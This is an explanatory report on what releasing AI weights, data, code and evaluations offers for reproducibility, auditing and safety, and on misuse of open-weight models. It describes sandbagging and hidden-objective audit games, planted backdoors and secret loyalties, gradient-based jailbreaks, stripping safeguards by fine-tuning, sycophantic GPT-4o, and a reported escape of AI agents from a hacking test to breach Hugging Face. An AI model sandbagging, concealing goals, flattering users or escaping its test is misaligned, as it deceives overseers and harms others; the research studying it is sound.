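# Openness in AI, part by part: what releasing weights, data, code and evaluations offers to reproducibility, independent testing and safety

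## What an AI release consists of and what outsiders use it for

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means making the parts of an AI system available to people outside the organisation that built it. Some developers offer only a website or a paid connection for sending questions and receiving answers. Others publish the finished model as a file that anyone can download and run, and a few also publish the data and software used to make it.

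The term "open source" comes from software, where it has a fairly settled meaning. Programmers write source code, a machine turns it into a working program, and anyone who has the code can inspect the program, change it or build it again. An AI model has no single equivalent of source code. People write the program that trains the model, but the model's behaviour comes from numbers that this program computes from a huge body of data, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. A developer can publish the numbers but withhold the data, or publish both but withhold the training program. It is therefore more useful to ask about each component, meaning any part of a model or system that a developer can release or withhold separately.

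### The components, in the order of their making

The most familiar case is the large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developers begin with training data, most of it text from the web. Data-processing code removes duplicates, filters out unwanted material and cuts the text into tokens, the short pieces that the model reads and writes. Training code then has the model repeatedly predict the next token in this text. After each batch of predictions, the code adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns input into output. Settings such as the size of each adjustment belong with the code, since different settings give a different model. Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments in training.

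The first result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset. Part of that data consists of example dialogues and solved tasks. Another part, called preference data, records which of two answers a person or another model judged better. Some developers also train a separate reward model on the preference data to score new answers without a person. This process produces the final weights, and sometimes compressed copies for smaller machines.

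Weights need inference software, which loads them into the model's architecture (the layout of calculations that the weights fill in) and computes answers. To measure the quality of those answers, developers need evaluation materials: the test questions, the exact wording of the prompts, the grading rules and a harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. A careful tester also keeps run records, which are full logs of each attempt with its inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors and final state. Most releases include some documentation, often a technical report and a "model card", a short statement of intended uses, known limits and test scores.

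Most people use a model only as part of a deployed system, which also includes the prompts, tools, filters, software and monitoring around the model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message arrives. Filters check what goes in and what comes out. They are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether developers train it into the model or place it around the model. The operator's logs record what users asked and what they got.

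*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between models and systems throughout. The paper came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in February 2024 with over 40 researchers and practitioners. The European Union's AI Act also separates the two, treating a model as a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Two companies can run identical weights and sell products that behave quite differently if one adds a strict filter and a long system prompt. An outsider who has the weights still lacks part of what shapes either product's answers.

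### Four purposes and one invented claim

Suppose a company announces that its model M answered 350 of the 500 questions on a test correctly, a score of 70%. An outsider should ask for different things depending on what they want to do with that claim.

Re-running means using the same components to obtain the same outputs. To do this, the checker asks for M's weights, the inference software with its version number and settings, the 500 prompts exactly as the company sent them, and the company's 500 recorded answers for comparison. If the new answers match the old ones question by question, the checker has good reason to believe the record is genuine. This result is useful but narrow, because if the company's grading program marked 40 wrong answers as right, a faithful re-run would repeat the mistake.

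An outside party replicates an evaluation by measuring the model again and obtaining the reported score within the expected error, even if individual answers differ. The checker doesn't need the weights if the company lets her send questions to the model, but she does need the test questions or a fresh set of the same kind, the prompt format, the number of attempts allowed per question and the grading rules. Basdevant and colleagues note that even spacing, punctuation and capital letters in a prompt can have an important effect on a language model's performance.

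The company's score and the checker's can differ by chance. If the model's true success rate is 70%, a score on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If the checker writes 500 new questions of equal difficulty, both scores carry that error, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.9 points. A second score of 66% is then quite compatible with the company's 70%, while 60% is hard to explain by chance. If the checker uses the original 500 questions, the scores should be closer, because the choice of questions no longer adds to the difference.

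An audit is an outside check of whether claims about a model's behaviour or how it was made are true. The auditor may accept that M got 350 answers right but doubt that the score means what customers will think it means. The test questions or their answers may have been in M's training data, a problem called contamination. To find out, she needs the data itself or someone who will search it for her. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a paper from ETH Zurich, that users of a model with closed data cannot tell whether a benchmark score comes from ability or from training on the benchmark. The company may also have tried thirty prompt formats and published the best result, which she could discover only from its run records and internal test results. Or the version of M on sale may differ from the one tested, in which case she needs access to the deployed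 system.

Retraining means training a new model from the published data, code and settings. The checker needs all the training and fine-tuning data, the code that processed it, and the training code with every setting. She also has to find the computers. She then gives the new model the 500 questions. She should not expect a copy of M, because current large-scale training is not deterministic. Zingg and colleagues explain that running the same code twice on the same data gives different weights. If the new model scores close to 70%, that supports the company's account of how it made M, but does not prove that M's published weights came from that process.

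A release that serves the most demanding of these purposes may still not serve the others. For example, a checker could have everything she needs to retrain M and still lack the run records that an auditor would want.

### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, the checker can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to replicate M's score if she has the test materials, and to compare M's answers over time for signs that the company has swapped the model. Grey-box access adds partial access to internals, such as the probabilities M assigned to each possible answer, or limited fine-tuning on the company's servers.

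With white-box access, the checker has the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would change the output). She can run M on her own machines and knows that the model she tests is the one she uses. Outside-the-box access covers the model's training data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results. White-box access does not include these, so someone can have all of M's weights without knowing what text it was trained on.

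Publishing a component gives everyone access to it, but a developer can also publish nothing and grant any of these kinds of access to a few chosen evaluators. People can't always use a published component. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines what it takes to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta has published. Even at reduced numerical precision, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. At about $25,000 each, buying them would cost an outside tester at least $200,000 or so. Renting costs less at first, but a university group may still be unable to afford to run the model.

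### Attempts to classify openness

An early and influential scheme is a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access:

- fully closed, such as Google's image generator Imagen;
- gradual or staged release, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which the company published in four sizes over nine months in 2019;
- hosted access through a website or app, such as the image generator Midjourney;
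- access through a cloud service or programming interface (API), such as GPT-3;
- downloadable, where the developer publishes the model but withholds other components, such as the training data;
- fully open, such as BLOOM, a multilingual model that over 1,000 researchers built together.

The scale is easy to grasp, but a system's position on it doesn't show which components are missing. Staged release also describes timing, whereas the other levels describe what people can access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 may count as downloadable today. She also sorted components by use, into the model itself, components for risk analysis and components for replication, which is closer to what someone checking a system needs to know.

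Basdevant and colleagues map the components of AI models and systems instead of grading openness on a scale. Their model stack has three columns, for datasets, code and weights. Their system stack puts the model in the middle, with the product above it (interface, system prompts, usage data) and the infrastructure below it (chips, storage, drivers). Documentation, licences and safeguards are attributes that can apply to any component. The map deliberately includes no list of requirements, so it cannot be used to decide whether a given model should be called open.

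*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) grades releases by dividing 17 components into three classes, each of which includes the one before. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including evaluation results. White, Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little for outsiders to evaluate the model or confirm all the producer's claims. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the evaluation data and the code for training, inference and evaluation. An outsider could then test M's 70% score but could not search its training data for the test questions. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints.

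A release also fails to qualify if a required component lacks an open licence, although training datasets may carry any licence or none. Many models would fail this condition. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence.

A model's openness rating can depend heavily on the scheme used. BLOOM is fully open on Solaiman's scale, but White and colleagues classify the same files as only "source-available" because the licence restricts how people may use them. That restriction hardly matters to someone checking a test score, but it may matter a good deal to a company planning to sell a product built on BLOOM.

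### The dispute over describing training data

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a system must come with terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Its developer must supply the weights and the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system. The developer need not release the training data itself, but must provide "data information", which is enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

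Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a consensus that the key elements of an AI system are training data, code for training and running the system, and model parameters. The disagreement is about whether a description of the training data can substitute for the data itself.

The Open Source Initiative defended its choice not to require all the training data in a question-and-answer page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. One reason it gives is legal. A hospital may train a model on patient records it has no right to publish, and text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. Requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to models trained on freely shareable material. The organisation also argues that training data is not source code. People change a finished model by training it further, which does not require the original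 data, and the volunteers it consulted judged the training and data-processing code more important for modification than the data.

Critics objected to the Open Source AI Definition. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, wrote for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, that software freedom advocates had feared this moment for decades. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) lists among the main complaints the missing requirement for open data, doubts that "open source" can apply to AI at all, and fears that the looser use will make the term meaningless. A year after the definition's release, two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, still rejected it. Meta also objected, but for a different reason. According to OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition*, which relays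 a report by The Verge, Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition because the company withholds the training data and restricts commercial use by applications with over 700 million users, and a company spokesperson replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one means the freedom to modify a system or the freedom to study it. The Open Source Initiative has a good argument on modification, since people fine-tune models every day without seeing the original data. Its position is weaker on study, and it concedes on its own page that openly shared data is the best way to let users study a system. A statement that M learned from "filtered web text" does not help anyone find out whether that text included the 500 questions. The Definition also gives no test for when two systems are "substantially equivalent", so a developer and a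 critic can read the same description and disagree about whether it is detailed enough. The rules on shareable data are somewhat unclear, because the organisation insists in its answers that developers must share it, while the Definition's text requires only a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it.

### Where well-known models stood in October 2026

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer withholds everything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and the code and settings its developer used to make it. Zingg and colleagues sorted models by whether the weights, the data and the "pipeline" (the code and documentation behind the model) were public as of October 2026. They call fully open models "fully transparent".

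| What is public | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fully closed) | OpenAI GPT-5 family, Anthropic Claude, Google Gemini 3, xAI Grok 4 |
| Data or pipeline, without weights | No notable examples |
| Weights only | Meta Llama 4, Alibaba Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3, Moonshot Kimi K2 |
| Weights and data | Zyphra Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
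| Weights, data and pipeline (fully open) | Ai2 OLMo, EleutherAI Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Hugging Face SmolLM3, NVIDIA Nemotron 3 |

Developers often describe the models in the "weights only" row as open source, which White and colleagues call false promotion. Zingg and colleagues, citing earlier surveys, report that developers release only the weights for most models claimed to be transparent.

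A model can be in the top category, "fully open", even if some of its training data is not public. NVIDIA holds back some of Nemotron 3's training data because it has no right to redistribute it, and a small fraction of SmolLM3's data is also unreleased. Both still count as fully open because Zingg and colleagues require only a large portion of the data to be public. They class the older Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates, whose makers released a smaller part of the data, as "weights only". How much data counts as a large portion is a matter of judgement, and for someone checking M's score it matters a great deal whether the test questions are in the part that stayed private. Many fully open models were also trained partly on text generated by a less open model, and the release may contain nothing about how that other model was made.

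### What the Columbia Convening left open

Basdevant and colleagues mapped the components but did not decide how many of them a given purpose needs. They asked what minimum set of components reproducibility and replicable evaluation would each require. They also asked how the answers could hold for the next generation of AI, such as systems that are more "objective-based" than today's language models, meaning roughly that they work towards a stated objective instead of predicting text. The minimum for reproducibility depends on whether someone wants to re-run M or retrain it. Re-running M requires its weights and inference software but not the training data. Someone retraining it needs the data and the training code, and could begin without the weights.

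## Model weights: what researchers can do with them

Anyone who downloads M's weights and has the hardware to run them can do everything that black-box access allows, without query limits or an account that could be suspended. They can also inspect the computation behind each answer and change the weights to see the effect. How much this helps a safety researcher depends on her question, and experiments comparing auditors with different levels of access have given mixed results.

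### A fixed copy

A weights file has a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so two laboratories that get the same hash know they are testing the same model. Users of a closed model cannot check this and, as Zingg and colleagues point out, have to trust the developer to serve the model it advertises and not to change its behaviour in a later update. They may notice that the answers have changed, but they cannot tell whether the developer altered the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

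The developer also cannot take back a downloaded copy. Suppose a researcher reports in March that M gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and the company replaces M in June. If she has the weights, another group can repeat her test years later, but if M was only available through the company's website, nobody can check her result. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider lasting access to the same model important for independent replication, even after the developer has moved to a newer version.

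A matching hash does not show that the company's own product runs on the published weights, and identical weights can give somewhat different answers when run on different software. Permanence is also a drawback if the model turns out to be dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but cannot undo a release.

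### Probabilities, activations and gradients

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the inference software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. This helps testers estimate how often a model will do something rare. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the outputs needs about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, whereas a tester with the probabilities can calculate that answer's probability directly. The calculation covers only one exact wording, though, and the same bad advice can come in thousands of wordings, so the tester still needs to do some sampling. Charnock and colleagues also mention that test results vary less from run to run when evaluators can use probabilities. A developer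 can supply the probabilities through grey-box access, so a tester doesn't strictly need the weights for this.

Activations help explain a wrong answer. If a model labels a false statement true, the output alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the relevant information or computes the right answer and then outputs another. Researchers collect activations from many replies known to be honest or dishonest, train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups, and then apply it to activations from new replies. They can also add numbers to the activations while the model is running, a method called steering, and observe how the answer changes.

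Gradients make it easier to search for inputs that get a harmful answer out of M. A black-box tester has to guess at prompts and try them. With gradients, she can compute which changes to the input would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, make them, and repeat. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to a model's internal state made such attacks more effective than queries alone. An evaluator who finds no successful attack this way has better evidence that none exists than one who tried a few hundred prompts by hand, although neither has proved it.

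### Fine-tuning to find the upper limit

A model can have dangerous skills and still score low on a test of them. The tester may have prompted it badly, its safety training may have made it refuse, or it may be "sandbagging" (performing below its true ability on an evaluation). Black-box testing shows only that a model can do at least as well as its best observed result. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the task can show how much more it can do, and gives some idea of what a malicious user could get from it after removing its safeguards.

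Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this in a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations. A red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify those models. In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes on the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrongly flagged all three that had not been trained to underperform. In the second phase, it could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

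Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the missing ability. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much to an evaluator deciding whether a model is dangerous, because she mainly needs the higher score. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-trained models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. They also had only one blue team and a few models, so they could not estimate how often the method works.

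### Auditors with and without the weights

The best-known experiment on auditors' access is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high marks by exploiting flaws in how training graded its answers, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Teams of human auditors then tried to find the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what is evidently the same contest, in which a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

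The design can't show that the weights made the difference, because the successful teams also had access to the training data. There was also only one API team, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up in which AI agents played the same game many times, which human auditors cannot do once they know the answer. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools (software for making sense of activations) found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

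Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training made the versions less likely to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each version with ordinary chat access and one additional tool, and could submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts for each combination of version and tool.

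With chat alone the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools did not look inside the model at all:

- In the most successful one, a second AI model wrote many pieces of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format (58.0%).
- Another had the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%).
- The third forced the target to begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%).

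The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on versions with stronger training against confession. The worst tool, which steered the activations towards honesty, brought overall success down to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

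This is good evidence that access to internals doesn't automatically improve an audit, but it is weaker evidence that auditors can do without the weights. The three best tools all require control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Anyone running the weights has this control, but someone using an ordinary chat window does not. The agent was also bad at using what the white-box tools found. One version of the audited model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label, picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent still kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating, which a more capable auditor might have caught.

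Black-box methods may work best when the model's own text reveals the problem. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted a bias in models and measured how often each model's written reasoning explicitly used it. This rate correlated strongly (0.79) with the success of black-box auditing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models trained to favour a particular party under certain conditions. Five standard black-box techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time until auditors learned whom the model favoured, even when they already knew what would activate it. This result shows that black-box tests can fail, but it does not by itself show that examining the model's activations would have succeeded. *AI Integrity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that white-box methods can often find backdoors (behaviours that only a specific trigger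 sets off) that black-box tests miss, and argues that black-box evaluation alone is not enough for national security.

### How much access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each additional degree of access helps. In their most relevant experiment, they tested probes for detecting lies by four open-weight models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They varied how far into the model a probe had access and how many labelled transcripts it was trained on. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

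| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text, with or without probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same plus activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, a probe with one layer of activations and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with thirty times as much data but no activations. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor may therefore need much less than the full weights to detect lies of this kind, if the developer will share that layer's activations.

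The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it dropped to about chance. More data made the problem worse in most cases. The training examples came from conversations in which the model had been instructed to lie, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the effect of that instruction. Auditors looking for an uncatalogued form of deception would probably get scores well below 0.98.

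How much access helped also depended heavily on the question. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people, seeing its internals barely helped, which makes sense because the question is about outputs. In another test, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction could detect this no better than chance, however much data she had. Seeing further inside the classifier helped at every step except the middle layer. These were tiny artificial classifiers, so the exact numbers won't carry over to language models, but the reasoning probably will, since a dishonest developer can swap a single answer more easily than it can fake all the activations that should accompany it.

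Most of this research would have been impossible, or possible only inside an AI company, without open-weight models. To score auditors, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, so they usually plant a behaviour in a model. Taylor and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, as did Sheshadri and colleagues, and both teams released their altered models so that others could try new detection methods on them. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal workings, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually throughout training.

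### The Hugging Face investigation

Open weights can also matter to people who are not studying the model. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems and taken credentials. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face did not know this when it began to investigate, and it wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

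According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse an intrusion using leading models through commercial APIs. This required submitting large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

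Accounts differ on which closed models failed. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions one unnamed American model, while CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, said at a conference in Helsinki that the company had tried several. He also said that one advantage of an open model was that the company could adapt it and quickly train it further.

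The investigators needed a model that no outside provider could block. They also benefited from keeping the log, and the credentials it referred to, on their own computers. A provider could solve the first problem by relaxing its safeguards for vetted security teams, but the investigators would still have to send it the log. Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance to promote open AI tools for defenders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open models could instead help attackers more than defenders where attackers have a strong advantage, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the question. Hugging Face itself advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

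The models behind the attack remained closed. Goyal and colleagues report that the three outside researchers who examined OpenAI's side of the incident could not query the main model involved. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an outside team that arrives after an incident can normally see only inputs, outputs and external behaviour unless the model's owner cooperates. If the attacker had used an identifiable open-weight model, investigators could have downloaded the same weights and tested how the model responded to the same situation.

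### What a weights file leaves unexplained

Researchers who have M's weights can't read them like code because, as Zingg and colleagues write, the weights have no clear semantic link to the model's behaviour. Probes and sparse autoencoders are attempts to get round this problem, but the experiments above show that they are still unreliable. In the sandbagging contest, harmless habits that the red team had trained into the models set off false alarms in the probes. Missing a real problem is just as possible, so an auditor who has searched all of M's activations and found no hidden objective can't certify that M has none.

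The weights also don't reveal the training data, though a researcher can check whether M assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of the 500 test questions. That would be a reason to suspect contamination, but the wording may just be common on the web. The check can also miss contamination, because a model can learn from a question without memorising it. *AI Integrity* recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data, which fits the finding that Anthropic's auditing agents relied on both.

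### The cost of running the largest models

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 1.4 terabytes. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the weights. At $25,000 each, the price used earlier for an H100, they would cost $450,000. The model also needs memory for its activations and the text it is working on, so the real number of accelerators is higher.

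Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory, because the machines must also hold a gradient for each weight and usually two running averages of past gradients. With all four numbers stored at 16 bits, a model of this size needs 22.4 terabytes, or 280 accelerators. Researchers can avoid most of the extra memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Sheshadri and colleagues did this, but they still had to run the full model.

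By comparison, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on two accelerators, which helps explain why so much outside research uses models of about that size. *AI Integrity* warns that comprehensive audits become expensive for models with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Tse and colleagues see some benefit in the cost, because it limits misuse of the largest open models mainly to well-funded groups. The cost also means that an outside researcher may be able to download a model of 2.8 trillion weights and confirm its hash, but have to run experiments on one forty times smaller without knowing whether the results apply to the larger model.

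## Model weights: misuse, irreversibility and safeguards that survive release

Access to a model's weights lets researchers fine-tune it to find out how capable it is, but it also lets malicious users fine-tune it to do harm. The developer of a closed model can still intervene when something goes wrong, while the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on protections built into the weights before release, which so far have usually been weak.

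### Controls that end at release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. While a company serves M through an API, it can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse, close the accounts of people who break its rules, and filter out dangerous requests and answers. Once other people run M on their own machines, the company can't see what they ask, cut off their access or make them keep the filters. Tse and colleagues add that it can no longer ensure that M's output carries a watermark or other label identifying it as AI-generated, which makes fake images and text harder to trace.

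A licence can still prohibit harmful uses, but the developer has to find the people who break it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly forbade. According to Tse and colleagues, people who upload modified copies of a model don't reliably carry over the original restrictions.

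The developer also can no longer withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, in the same way. Casper and colleagues say that model had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Hugging Face could delete the page, but existing copies would remain, and hosting platforms already struggle to identify models that break their rules.

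### Why a later patch does not help

People install security updates for a web browser because the security hole puts them at risk, but a patch for a dangerous model usually protects someone other than the user. Suppose the company that published M discovers that M gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and releases M 1.1, which refuses. Anyone who wants that help will keep the old version. The possible victims may never have heard of M, and they cannot update a stranger's copy. Even if 99% of users switch to M 1.1, it makes little difference, because the remaining 1% will include the people the company was worried about.

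A patch can still help with flaws that harm the model's own operator. If hidden text in a document can trick M into leaking a hospital's records, the hospital has good reason to install a fix. But the company cannot install the fix itself, as it could with a closed model. The company may also have trouble making a fix. Zingg and colleagues write that there is no simple, robust way to patch a language model, because the cheap methods do not hold up and retraining is very expensive.

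The only safeguard that remains in a published model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and people with modest skills can remove it cheaply. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. Most people who misuse a model don't need to modify it themselves, since a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

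Closed models also have weak safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past a model's safeguards about half the time. But the developer of a closed model, unlike one who has released the weights, has a chance of noticing the attack and can then block the account or strengthen the filter for all users at once.

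### How much current open-weight models refuse

GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in of July 2026, shows that a model can have strong capabilities without equally strong safeguards. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it against two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 is incomplete because Opus refused too often for SaferAI to finish the benchmark.

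A model that refuses fewer requests is more useful both to defenders, such as Hugging Face's investigators, and to attackers. A refusal test alone cannot show which group gains more.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, was somewhat more favourable, calling GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) but blocked some other requests. The two evaluators therefore agree about hacking, and their other results need not conflict because they used different tasks. CAISI put the model's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on its narrower cyber tasks. In its full assessment, CAISI also measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written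 to get past a model's refusals), but cautioned that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well they perform on such a test.

Some open-weight models are further behind the closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, by the US and UK institutes. On 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which was the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

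The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Its 2026 edition, as Tse and colleagues cite it, says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk, and the report does not treat findings like these as a case against openness in general. But a few months earlier, the update by Bengio and colleagues had called the technical means of reducing that risk immature.

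Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, was more cautious with its successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested it first, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote. A delay like this gives defenders some time to prepare, but the weights still can't be recalled after release.

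### Testing the worst case before release

A developer usually reports how often its new open-weight model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this measures only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. To estimate what such an attacker could achieve, a developer can fine-tune its own model for harm, keep the result private and measure how dangerous it has become.

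Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with good technical skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist questions and practice with a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

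OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study's main baseline was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune them.

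| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
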